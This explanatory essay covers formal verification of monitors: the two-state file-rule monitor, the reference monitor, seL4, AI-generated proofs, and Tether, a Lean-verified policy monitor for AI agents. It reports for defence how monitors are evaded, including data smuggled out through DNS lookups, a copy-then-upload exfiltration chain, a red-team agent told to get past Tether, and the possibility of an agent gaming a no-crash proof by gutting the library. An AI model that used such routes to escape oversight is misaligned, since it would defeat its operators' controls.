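# Why a monitor that reasons cannot be proved correct as a simple mechanism can

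## What a monitor is and what a proof about one establishes

A monitor is a component that observes another system and decides whether to allow its actions, block them, or raise an alarm. A firewall is a monitor, and so is the part of an operating system that checks whether a program may open a file. Now that AI agents send email, run code and move money, engineers build monitors for agents too. Some of these are short programs that follow written rules, and others are language models that judge proposed actions.

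Some of the rule-following programs have been mathematically proved correct. Formal verification means proving that a component meets its specification (an exact statement, in logic or mathematics, of what it must do) for every input the specification covers, whereas testing checks only the inputs somebody tried. No comparable proof exists for a language model that acts as a monitor.

Two rules illustrate the difference. The file rule forbids an agent from sending anything over the network after it has read a secret file. The fraud rule forbids an agent from sending a message that helps someone commit fraud. Both rules fit in one line of English, but a student can prove a monitor for the file rule correct in an afternoon, while nobody knows how to begin such a proof for the fraud rule.

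### The file rule, worked in full

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) draws a monitor for the file rule as a machine with two states, here called clean (the agent has not read the secret) and tainted (it has). In either state, the agent can read the secret, send something, or do something else. Two states and three kinds of event make six cases, which completely define the monitor.

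| State | Event | Verdict | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | read secret | allow | tainted |
| clean | send | allow | clean |
| clean | other | allow | clean |
| tainted | read secret | allow | tainted |
| tainted | send | block | tainted |
| tainted | other | allow | tainted |

(Schneider's monitor shuts the program down at a forbidden send. This one only drops the send, a kind of difference he treats as immaterial.)

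Testing cannot settle whether this monitor always works. There are about 3.5 billion different sequences of just twenty events, and an agent may run for far longer than that. Induction settles it in six checks. Let the record be the list of events that the monitor has allowed so far, and consider two statements:

(A) The state is tainted exactly when the record contains a read.

(B) No send in the record comes after a read.

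B is the file rule itself. At the start, the record is empty and the state is clean, so both statements hold. Now suppose both hold and a new event arrives. If it is a read, it joins the record and the state is then tainted, so A holds. B also holds because no send has been added. An "other" event affects neither statement. If the event is a send and the state is clean, then by A the record contains no read, so the new send cannot come after one. If it is a send and the state is tainted, the monitor blocks it and the record doesn't change. Every row of the table therefore preserves both statements, so they hold after any number of events.

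The proof needs statement A because the second row of the table depends on "clean" meaning that no read has happened, and B alone does not establish that. Much of the skill in larger proofs goes into finding statements like A. The same method works for larger policies. *Tether* (2026), which presents a policy monitor for AI agents, uses the same induction on the list of events for a policy of 24 rules and confirms the proof with the proof assistant Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

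The proof does not settle what counts as a "send". Schneider warns that there may be many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". For instance, a program can smuggle a file out through the lookups that turn web addresses into numbers. A monitor's translation layer labels raw activity as "read", "send" or "other". If it labels such a lookup "other", the secret gets out even though the theorem still holds.

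### The fraud rule, and why its proof never starts

On paper, the fraud rule needs an even simpler machine, with one state and two kinds of event. It blocks any message that helps a fraud and allows every other message, so the proof by induction is trivial.

What the proof establishes then depends on the predicate, the test that sorts messages into the two kinds. Schneider requires each predicate to be a computable function that returns true or false for every event. A programmer can, with effort, write one for "send" by listing the operations that put data on the network, but nobody can write one for "helps a fraud". A message that gives an account number and asks for payment by Friday is an invoice if it comes from a supplier and a crime if it comes from somebody impersonating the supplier, and the two messages can match letter for letter. They differ in who owns the account and what the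 sender intends, and neither is in the text.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) finds the same division within a single email and payments assistant. One policy caps the total the assistant may transfer to any recipient in a day, and another forbids all sending after the user revokes access. A counter and a flag are enough to check these exactly. Another policy forbids emailing personal information to anyone not on an approved list. A judge that makes mistakes has to decide whether an email contains personal information, even though that is surely an easier notion than fraud.

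One can always define a property exactly, for example by letting "helps a fraud" mean "a certain classifier gives the message a score above 0.5". Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) do this openly in *BEAVER*, a method for verifying language models. They write that "properties such as harmfulness have no complete formal specification", so they fix a decidable test in advance and offer guarantees relative to that test. But if the classifier is itself the monitor, the proof shows only that the monitor blocks whatever it flags, which is equally true of a monitor that flags nothing. To find out whether it catches frauds, researchers label a set of cases and measure the miss rate, which is the share of real violations that the monitor lets pass, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

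A better reply is to change the rule. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) ask how one could specify a car's module that tells humans from other objects, and suspect that some learned components are impossible to specify. They advise specifying the whole car instead, with the requirement that it keep a minimum distance from every object. The analogue here would be "no payment to an account off the approved list". That rule is exact and a small monitor can enforce it, but it differs from the original rule because it blocks payments to an honest new supplier and allows fraud through an approved account.

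### Three things a proof needs

Seshia and colleagues list the inputs to any formal verification as a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the relation between them as

E, M ⊨ P

which reads: in environment E, component M satisfies property P. For the file rule, P is statement B and M is the six-row table. E is a list of assumptions that the proof took for granted. Every read and every send must reach the monitor as an event before it takes effect. The monitor must be able to stop a send. Nothing except the monitor's own code may write to the variable that holds the state.

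Any of these assumptions can fail on a real machine while the proof stays valid. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold, and it includes parts that nobody has proved correct, such as the processor. Even seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, depends on such assumptions.

When the monitor is a language model, M is the clearest of the three, since the model is a file of numbers and a known sequence of arithmetic operations. P is missing, for the reasons above. E is a poor fit because nobody expects a learned component to be right on every conceivable input, only on the kind it will meet. Wing therefore replaces E with D, a description of the data, including data the component has not yet seen. She asks how anyone could trust that description, and suggests checking it statistically or starting with one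 small enough to inspect by hand. Trusting D is harder for a monitor than for most applications, because the people who write the messages can choose ones that fall outside it.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

P must also be a rule that a monitor can enforce. A monitor observes only one run of a program, and only the part of that run that has already happened. Schneider derived three conditions that a rule must meet to be enforceable with so little information. The rule must judge each run by itself, without reference to other possible runs. If a partial run breaks the rule, no continuation may repair the violation, because the program could stop at that point. And every violation must be detectable after finitely many steps.

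Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties. Formally, a rule is a safety property if every run that violates it has some step *i* such that every run with the same first *i* steps also violates it. The file rule is a safety property, and step *i* is the forbidden send.

Schneider gives familiar examples of rules that are not safety properties. "No information flows from *x* to *y*" fails because it depends on the values *y* would have taken in other runs. "Nobody waits forever for the printer" fails because any wait might still end. Adding a deadline in seconds turns the printer rule into a safety property, but a monitor still cannot enforce it, because it cannot stop time from passing. Being a safety property is therefore necessary for a rule to be enforceable by such a monitor, but not sufficient.

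A monitor that may hold actions back and release them later can enforce a somewhat wider range of properties. For example, it could enforce "a confirmation eventually follows every payment" by buffering each payment until the confirmation arrives. Ray shows that a gate that must allow or block each irreversible action as it arrives cannot do this, and so can enforce only safety properties.

The fraud rule fails for a different reason, which is that no perfect oracle for fraud exists. Sending a bad message happens at a definite point in the record, so the rule would be a safety property if somebody supplied the predicate that identifies bad messages. (If "helps" depends on what the recipient does next week, the violation is not in the record, and the rule is not a safety property either.) Ray's central theorem assumes an error-free oracle that answers the semantic questions. A deterministic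 gate can then enforce exactly those safety policies whose history its own machinery can track, so a perfect fraud oracle would make the proof possible again.

### Anderson's requirements

The demand that a monitor be provably correct goes back to the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of a panel that assumed a malicious user who was already logged in and free to write programs. The panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user may do.

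The panel set three requirements. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, or an attacker will alter it. The system must always invoke it, because any program exempt from checking becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that the checks work in every case. The panel found that GCOS III, an operating system then in use, failed this last requirement because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. The panel also rejected attack exercises as a substitute for complete analysis and testing. Teams of friendly attackers had broken into every system they tried, but the panel argued that even a failed attack would leave the security of the system unknown.

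A reasoning monitor, a language model that works through a case in text before giving its verdict, can meet at least part of this list. Engineers can route every action through it. They can also keep its weights where the agent cannot reach them, but this is only part of tamper-proofing. The monitor reads text that an attacker may have written, and the right text can flip a verdict without any change to the monitor itself.

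The size requirement is the one that a reasoning monitor plainly fails. The models that Wadhwa and colleagues examine have between 4 and 70 billion parameters. A parameter is not an instruction, so the comparison with GCOS III is loose, but the parameters are also harder to check. An analyst could check each GCOS III instruction against the purpose its programmers wrote it for. Training produced the parameters, and no design document exists to check them against. Wing likens a deep network to a tangle of if-then-else statements that no human would be likely to write.

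### Rice's theorem is not the main obstacle

Some writers offer a broader explanation based on Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. To prove this for monitors, we can take any program Q and build a monitor that first runs Q to the end, discards the result, and then follows the six-row table. This monitor is correct if Q halts, but it never gives a verdict if Q runs forever. An algorithm that could sort all correct monitors from incorrect ones could therefore tell which programs halt, and Turing proved that no algorithm can. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) builds on Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can certify a general AI as safe.

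The theorem, however, is about arbitrary programs, and a designer can choose which programs to accept. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument and proposes building the system from parts that have proofs and discarding designs for which no proof can be found. The two-state monitor, for example, is a program whose behaviour was proved to follow the file rule in one paragraph.

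Rice's theorem also does not apply to one fixed neural network with inputs of bounded size. Such a network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops. If its input has L bits, there are 2^L possible inputs, so in principle one could run the network on all of them. A language model that writes text before it answers might never produce its end marker, but developers cap the length of the output, so the computation is still finite. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) places questions about a fixed network of a common kind, such as whether it hides a backdoor, in known classes of decidable problems.

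A check that is possible in principle can still be impractical. Melo and colleagues suggest 2^80 steps as a tractable limit. At eight bits per character, there are 2^80 possible ten-character messages, so checking each one individually would already reach that limit.

Methods smarter than brute enumeration also have limits. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines the problem of deciding whether any input makes a transformer encoder, a close relative of today's language models, answer "accept". For a monitor, the corresponding question is whether any forbidden message gets through. The problem is undecidable in general. With a bound on input length, it becomes decidable but NP-complete or harder. With numbers of fixed width, as on real hardware, it is decidable and NEXPTIME-hard, which rules out any method that runs in polynomial time on all such networks.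 These are worst-case results, and particular networks can be easier to check. Researchers have proved properties of the small ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance, though the computation needed for such checks can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a single fixed, finite system is decidable, but argues that a system that rewrites itself needs a new certificate after every change. This is correct, and it is a problem for monitors that keep learning in service. A designer can avoid it by freezing the weights and verifying each new release. The same paper argues that any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, and is therefore equally impossible to prove correct. This argument has some force for the fraud rule, since recognising a fraud may take as much knowledge of the world as committing one. It is false for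 the file rule, which the two-state monitor enforces on an agent of any ability as long as the assumptions in E are true.

### No specification, or too large to check

Melo and colleagues also describe a shortcut that runs a judge function on every output of the AI and replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless default. The combined system then satisfies the judge by construction, however large and opaque the AI inside it is. This setup is a monitor, and they concede that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

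The lack of a specification and the difficulty of checking are separate obstacles to a proof, and a monitor can have one without the other. A filter with forty banned phrases is small enough to check in minutes, but nobody can prove that it stops fraud, because fraud has no exact specification. A collision-avoidance network can have an exact numerical specification and still take a great deal of computation to check. A reasoning monitor for the fraud rule has both problems.

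Better algorithms and smaller networks may reduce the computation that checking requires, and in some cases it has already fallen. For one given prompt and one chosen test, Wadhwa and colleagues compute guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's response passes, for models of up to 70 billion parameters. But more computing power can't supply the missing specification. Someone with an unlimited computer could run a fraud monitor on every possible message and record every verdict, but would still have no specification to check the verdicts against.

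## The seL4 kernel: a small mechanism proved correct

seL4 is an operating-system microkernel, which means that it contains only the parts of an operating system that need full control of the processor. Drivers, file systems and network code run outside it as ordinary programs. In 2009 researchers at NICTA, an Australian laboratory, finished a proof that the kernel's C code follows its specification.

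seL4 is also a monitor. Programs on seL4 hold capabilities, which are tokens that name an object (a block of memory, say, or a channel to another program) and list what the holder may do to it. The kernel stores the tokens itself, so no program can forge one. To reach anything outside its own memory, a program makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, and the kernel checks the capability before it acts. This comes close to the reference monitor that Anderson's panel described in 1972. At about 10,000 verified lines, the kernel is also small enough for the complete analysis that the panel wanted.

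### One system call at four levels

Program A uses the system call Send to pass a message to program B through a channel. The proof describes this event at several levels of detail.

| Level | What Send looks like there |
|---|---|
| Security policy | A may affect B only if the policy lets A write to B. |
| Abstract specification | If A's capability lacks the send right, refuse. If a program is waiting to receive, give it the message. Otherwise A joins the list of waiting senders. |
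| C code | Test one bit of the capability, follow pointers through a linked list to the first waiting program, copy the message. |
| Machine code | Load, compare, branch and store instructions. |

(An executable design sits between the specification and the C code as a further layer.)

Each level refines the one above it. Refinement means that everything the lower level can do is something the higher level permits. To prove it for the C code, the team defined a relation R between a state *a* of the specification and a state *c* of the real memory. For Send, R requires that the specification's list of waiting programs matches what you get by following the C code's pointers from the head of the queue to its tail. It also requires that the specification's set of rights contains "send" exactly when the corresponding bit in memory is 1. The team then had to prove, for every system call:

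if R(*a*, *c*) holds and the code can go from *c* to *c′*, then the specification can go from *a* to some *a′* such that R(*a′*, *c′*) holds.

Induction extends this to runs of any length, as it did for the file rule. seL4's proof needs many helper statements like statement A in the file rule's proof. One is that the linked list never loops back on itself, since otherwise the C code could follow pointers forever. The proof must also show that the code never performs an operation whose effect C leaves undefined. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* explains that the verified code therefore has no buffer overflows, null-pointer errors or memory leaks, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

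Refinement is useful because a rule that holds in every run of the specification also holds in every run of the code. The team could therefore prove integrity (no program changes data without authorisation) for the short specification and apply the result to the code. The team also proved confidentiality (no program learns another's information without authorisation). No monitor can enforce confidentiality by watching a single run, but a proof about the kernel's code covers all the runs together.

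At the lowest layer of the proof, automatic tools check that the compiler's output does what the C code does, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The seL4 project cautions on its proofs page that not every hardware platform and configuration has proofs for every layer.

The original proof used 200,000 lines to verify 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) write in *Pre-QED* that the kernel took about two person-years to build and about twenty to verify.

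### What the proof takes for granted

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the proof's assumptions, including the correctness of two pieces of code. About 340 lines of assembly (on ARM processors) handle entry to the kernel, exit from it and direct access to hardware. About 1,200 lines of boot code bring the kernel to its starting state, where the proof begins. Together, the assembly and boot code make up roughly an eighth of what a programmer would call the kernel. The team reviews this code by hand and once proved an earlier version of the boot code correct.

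The proof holds only if the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts. It does not cover management of the caches or the TLB, a small store of recent address translations, and assumes that the assembly code handles both correctly. A cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory also voids the guarantee. The treatment of virtual memory is weaker than the rest of the proof, because people had to list the conditions under which the kernel's own memory accesses behave normally, and the proof assistant could not check whether the list was complete.

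Direct memory access is a more practical worry, because some devices, such as disk controllers, read and write memory without going through the processor. A badly programmed one can overwrite the kernel. Anderson's panel required that the system always invoke the monitor, and such a device bypasses it. The proof applies only if the system has no such devices or they behave correctly, so somebody has to verify the drivers of any that are present.

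The confidentiality proof assumes that its model includes every channel through which information can leak. The seL4 project acknowledges that this assumption is false, because the model omits timing channels. A program may still be able to extract information about another program's secrets by measuring how long operations take. The theorem remains valid, but it covers only the channels in the model.

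The last assumptions concern the logic and Isabelle, the proof assistant that checked most of the proof. The seL4 team considers these much less likely to cause trouble than the items above, but proof tools do have bugs. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes describes feeding random inputs to a verified compression program and finding a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that the program runs on.

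### The record since 2009

The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of testing and deployment, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code. It also reports no integrity defects since the team finished the integrity proof. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the places where the proof made assumptions about hardware or the compiler. They also found defects in unverified configurations, such as the multicore version.

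This is the project's own count, and it defines a "functional correctness defect" as a departure from the specification. The figure therefore excludes any unwelcome behavior that the specification permits. For this reason, the project still tests its verified code, partly to check whether the specification matches what the developers intended. The comparison with the unverified code is also imperfect, because multicore kernels are harder to write. Even so, the same project produced both, and the defects were in the unverified code.

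Outside testers found something similar in CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof. They tested its development version on random programs for about six CPU-years and could not make it produce wrong code, though they had done so with every other compiler they tried.

An engineer could use seL4 to protect a monitor for AI agents by running the agent and the monitor as separate programs. If the system were set up correctly, the integrity theorem would guarantee that the agent could not alter the monitor's code or weights. A large language model normally runs on a graphics processor, which accesses memory directly, so the assumption about such devices would need to be checked. The theorem would not guarantee that the monitor's verdicts were correct.

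### How proof became cheap

Verifying 10,000 lines of code took twenty person-years, which made this method impractical for nearly all software. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models would change this because their hallucinations do no harm here. The proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model generates another, so nobody has to trust the model.

As late as March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) presented a representative seL4 theorem that two general-purpose reasoning models could not prove, even after several rounds of feedback from the proof assistant. By October, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, had used AI agents to verify the whole kernel of xv6, a small Unix-like system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The work took 102 days, including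 the time to build the framework, or about seven person-months if both researchers worked on it full time.

Their proof starts from the bytes of the compiled kernel and a detailed model of the processor, so it covers the boot code, assembly and direct memory access that seL4's proof assumes to be correct. At 1.6 million lines, it is about 240 times as long as the code, roughly ten times seL4's ratio, though this hardly matters when no person reads it. In other respects it proves less than seL4's, with no confidentiality theorem and no guarantee that the system ever makes progress. A machine that printed nothing would satisfy the main theorem, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich suggest running the system to check that it produces output. The agents also needed a lot of direction, and their prompts came to about three times the length of the paper. The project found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the processor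 model, which was part of what the proof had to trust.

Anthropic, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), described a much broader effort that month with Theorem, a formal-methods company. They started from fuzz tests, which are short programs that feed random bytes to a library to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project maintains such tests for many open-source libraries. The method, as Lim and colleagues set it out, has these steps:

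1. Compile the library and its fuzz test into one program for RISC-V processors, with extra checks that turn invalid memory accesses into crashes.
2. Combine that program with a formal model of the processor and of Linux to generate a theorem, which is roughly that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB.
3. Have Anthropic's model Claude write a proof, and have the proof assistant Rocq check it.
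4. If the theorem is false because of a real bug, let Claude patch the library, regenerate the theorem and try again.

An agent could cheat at the last step by rewriting the library to do nothing, so that it never crashes. The developers penalised patches and audited them to discourage this.

The result was no-crash proofs for 239 test entry points in 123 libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026) and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The work also exposed hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes that random testing would rarely reach.

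The theorems hold for single-threaded programs with a fixed memory budget and all library code built in, running on modelled RISC-V hardware. Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that Anthropic acknowledges most people run these libraries on other processors and with a different standard C library. Leip's project has started on the common x86 processors, where even simple routines are harder to verify. For example, the routine that compares two strings takes 316 instructions in the x86 library that Leip examined and 14 in the RISC-V one.

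A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. In November, Google DeepMind reported proofs of stronger properties for the machine code of the reference library for Signal, the encryption protocol behind several messaging apps. The proofs, described in *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), run to about 6.5 million lines of Lean. The properties include forward secrecy, which means that a key stolen today does not expose earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation becomes secret again some time after a theft.

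The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor semantics, which people still have to get right. That is more than twice the length of seL4's entire verified code. The proofs cover a test program for one-to-one conversations, according to EconoTimes in *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). They don't cover group chats, the phone apps, key generation or side channels, according to VPNLab.io's editorial team in *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026).

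### Deciding what to prove

Lim and colleagues argue that the bottleneck has moved "from *how* to prove to *what* to prove". They illustrate this with a made-up library that reads a file in chunks. Before each read, the library should cut the request down to the number of bytes remaining, but it mistakenly uses the size of the whole file. The fuzz test opens a file, reads once and closes it. On a first read the whole file remains, so the mistake makes no difference, and the theorem that the test never crashes is true and provable. But if a user reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte file, the library allows the second read because 40 is less than 64. That read starts at byte 40 and runs 16 bytes past the end, so the library has a memory bug even though the proof is correct.

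They propose replacing the fuzz test with a program that makes every legal sequence of calls. They have built such programs for 29 libraries with the help of AI agents and released them as open challenges, because proofs over arbitrary sequences of calls are much harder.

A theorem can also be empty, meaning that it holds only because its premise is impossible. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI system that had to translate a deliberately false statement into Lean: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45.) The system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false statement became provable. The paper also cites an agent that got 89.5% of its formal statements to compile, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

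Specifications written by experts can contain errors too. In a dispute over libcrux, a verified cryptographic library, Symbolic Software (2026) reported two errors in the mathematical specification itself. seL4's specification has had years of expert work, outside review and use. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) worries that AI now produces too much verified software for this kind of scrutiny to keep up.

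Proofs that are easy to produce are most useful where people already agree on the statement to be proved. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote a complete, 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem fits on one line and mathematicians had agreed on its meaning for centuries, so the checkers only had to confirm that the statement Claude had proved was the theorem.

The rule against helping with fraud is at the opposite extreme. A team with unlimited proving agents could verify much of the software around a reasoning monitor, such as that no action runs before a verdict arrives and that a garbled or missing verdict counts as "block". Those statements are exact, and in 2026 proving them may take days where it once took years. But the agents would have no theorem to prove about whether the verdict itself is correct.

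It is unclear whether AI could also write the missing specification. It helped to write the ones for Signal and for the 29 libraries, but there it had code, documentation and published protocol descriptions to follow, and people to check the result. DeepMind's researchers also tested their specification by running the system on old versions of Signal with known flaws, which it correctly failed to verify, according to the account quoted in Schneier (2026), *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*. Someone could likewise test a draft definition of fraud by applying it to known frauds and counting how many it misses, but researchers can already measure a learned monitor's miss rate without any formal definition.

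## Tether: a proved policy monitor for AI agents

The two-state monitor for the file rule protected one file and watched for three kinds of event. But an agent that types commands into a computer can touch thousands of files, and one command can read, write and send all at once. Tether applies the same method of proof to such agents. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities presented it in November 2026. Its policy engine is written in the language of the proof assistant Lean, which has also checked a proof that no sequence of actions the policy allows can break any of seven guarantees.

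Tether runs each command before deciding whether to allow it, because the text of a command often doesn't show what the command will do. A command that starts a Python script, for instance, may read any file and contact any website. The command runs in a disposable layer on top of the file system, where it can read the real files but its changes go into a scratch area. A local proxy holds any network request it sends. A tracer records the command's system calls, and a translation layer called Isolate turns these into a list of abstract actions, such as "copy file A to file B". The policy engine then allows or denies each action.

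If the engine allows every action, Tether applies the changes to the real file system. If the engine denies any action, Tether discards the changes. A network request can't wait until the command has finished, since the command may need the reply to continue, so Tether checks everything the command has done up to that point and then forwards or drops the request. The proof for the file rule assumed that every event reaches the monitor before it takes effect, and these steps are meant to make that assumption true.

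The engine recognizes 11 abstract actions. Six concern files (read, write, create, delete, copy and concatenate), four concern the network (send, upload, receive and download), and the last is gaining privileges, such as by becoming the administrator.

### The same upload, allowed and then denied

In the running example of *Tether*, a company keeps its inventory in a file called servers.csv. The user wants the agent to read the inventory for local checks and to upload a harmless status report, report.txt, to an outside website. The inventory must not go there. The agent proposes three commands: upload the report, copy the inventory over the report, and upload the report again. The first and third commands have identical text, so a monitor that checks each command in isolation must give them the same verdict.

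Tether can tell them apart because it keeps a state with three parts, S = ⟨T, P, σ⟩:

- T is the label of the agent's context, which is the text that the agent has taken in so far.
- P is the agent's privilege level, either user or administrator.
- σ is a table that gives a label to every file and network address.

In the policy that the team tested, a label has two components. Confidentiality runs Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret, and integrity runs Trusted < Untrusted. The notation x ⊑ y means that x is no higher than y in either component, and x ⊔ y takes the higher of the two in each. Only confidentiality matters for the example. The inventory starts as Sensitive and everything else as Public. A simplified version of the upload rule is

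allow uploadNet(*src*, *dest*) if σ(*src*) ⊑ Public, and otherwise deny.

| Command | Report's label before | Verdict | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| upload the report | Public | allow | Public |
| copy the inventory over the report | Public | allow | Sensitive |
| upload the report | Sensitive | deny | Sensitive |

The second row does the work. When the agent copies a file *src* to a destination *d*, the engine updates one entry of the table:

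σ′(*d*) = σ(*src*) ⊔ loc(*d*)

Here loc(*d*) is a label on the folder that contains *d*. In the example it is Public, so the report's new label is Sensitive ⊔ Public = Sensitive. The formula omits the report's old label because the copy overwrites the old contents. If the agent later copied a public file over the report, the report would become Public again and the agent could upload it.

A copy leaves T unchanged, since the data moves without entering the agent's context. If the agent reads a file *r*, the engine raises T to T ⊔ σ(*r*). If the agent then writes text of its own to a file, the engine raises that file's label to at least T. The label therefore follows the data through both the agent's context and the file system, and the full upload rule checks both T and σ(*src*).

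The two-state monitor was much cruder because, once tainted, it blocked every later send, even of files that had nothing to do with the secret. Tether would still let the agent upload an unrelated public file after the third command above.

Some other monitors for agents, such as Amazon's Dogwood, keep a log of past events instead of labels. A rule over a log has to specify the chain of copies it matches. If an agent has *m* kinds of action that copy data, by *Tether*'s count a policy needs *m* + *m*² + … + *m*^*k* patterns to cover every chain of up to *k* copies. With three kinds of action and chains of up to four copies, that is 120 patterns. One rule over labels covers chains of any length. A rule over a log can instead block every file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would then block the unrelated public file too.

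### What Lean checked

The team tested a policy with 24 rules. The engine denies an action if any matching rule denies it, and allows the action if no rule matches. Lean checked some general facts about policies of this kind. For example, adding a more permissive rule cannot cancel a denial, the order of the rules makes no difference, and a denied action leaves the state unchanged.

The main theorem is about the 24 rules themselves. For any starting state ⟨T₀, P₀, σ₀⟩ and any finite list of actions that the policy allows, seven invariants hold, where ⟨T′, P′, σ′⟩ is the state at the end. Five limit changes to protected system files, gains in privilege, and the network addresses the agent may contact. The other two are about confidential data.

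**No secret access.** If the agent starts with nothing Secret in its context, then no Secret data ever enters it.

if T₀.C ⊑ Sensitive, then T′.C ⊑ Sensitive, and σ₀(*o*).C = Secret ⇒ not (*o* ⇝ ctx)

**No exfiltration.** Secret data reaches only local addresses, and Sensitive data reaches only local addresses or the application's own services, such as its database.

*o* ⇝ *h* and σ₀(*o*).C = Secret ⇒ *h* ∈ Local

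*o* ⇝ *h* and σ₀(*o*).C = Sensitive ⇒ *h* ∈ Local ∪ Services

In these formulas, C gives the confidentiality component of a label, *o* is a piece of data in its initial state, *h* is a network address, and the arrow ⇝ means "flows to".

The first half of "no secret access" has a proof as short as the one for the file rule. Only two of the 11 actions change T: reading a file and receiving data from the network. Each raises T to T ⊔ σ(*r*), where *r* is the source, and the policy allows each only if σ(*r*).C ⊑ Sensitive. If T.C was no higher than Sensitive before the action, it is no higher afterwards, because the higher of two such labels is still no higher than Sensitive. By induction, the claim holds after any number of actions.

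However, that half is only about labels, so an engine that failed to update σ after a copy could satisfy it while Secret data entered the agent's context under a Public label. The second half rules this out because ⇝ is defined by which actions moved the data, regardless of the labels. Proving the second half requires something like statement A from the file rule: wherever a piece of data has gone, the label there is at least as high as the label it started with.

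The team had a language model write the proofs and Lean check them. A user can state a new invariant and ask the model to prove it, with Lean again checking the proof. If the invariant is false, the model looks for a sequence of allowed actions that breaks it, and Lean confirms any it finds.

Other tools prove less about a policy. NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, a runtime for AI agents, includes a prover that either shows that a policy's permissions stay within the operator's limits or names an action that exceeds them. These checks cover single actions, not sequences. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, gives the ability to settle such checks as one reason for adopting the policy language Cedar.

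"No exfiltration" is weaker than seL4's confidentiality theorem because it covers only data that moves through the recorded actions, not what an observer could infer from the system's behaviour.

### The translation layer is tested, not proved

The theorem begins with a list of abstract actions and does not prove that the list matches what the command really did. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) notes the same limit in its own Lean proofs. Lean confirms that the theorems follow from the definitions, but applying them to a deployed system requires further assumptions that Lean does not check.

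Tether relies on many such assumptions. Its trusted computing base includes the Linux kernel, the tracer, the disposable file layer, the network proxy, the translation layer, and Lean's compiler and runtime. Linux has no proof like seL4's. But in the prototype, Lean runs the same definitions that the theorems are about, so there is no second version of the policy engine that could differ from the proved one.

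Most of the risk is in the translation layer, because it has to interpret system calls. When a process writes to a file, the translation layer reports a "write" if the process has read no other file, a "copy" if it has read one, and a "concatenate" if it has read several. The process may have written something unrelated to what it read, but system calls don't show which bytes came from where, and no method can recover this exactly for every program. The translation layer therefore assumes that the data flowed, which causes a false alarm when the assumption is wrong. Missing a real flow would be worse. The file would keep too low a label, and the engine could approve an upload that it should deny, even though all seven invariants would still hold for the list of actions it received.

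The team tested for missing flows in two ways. The first was fuzzing, in which a program generates a random chain of file operations and the abstract actions it should produce. The program then turns the chain into a real script, choosing at random among the many ways Linux offers to do each step, and runs the script under Tether. If the engine's verdict or final state differs from the expected one, the translation layer has a bug. The team also told an agent built on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to get past Tether in a small artificial environment, with ten tasks and up to 15 rounds on each. The tests exposed gaps in the translation layer, which the team fixed, and the agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions.

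A rate of 0% against one attacking model on ten tasks is weak evidence about how the monitor would fare against a stronger attacker. *Tether* fairly argues in the design's favour that each gap had a definite cause in ordinary code, and that a repair removes that cause for good. A change to a language model's prompt, by contrast, may stop one bad verdict but leave a similar one in place. This argument applies only to known gaps and gives no estimate of how many remain.

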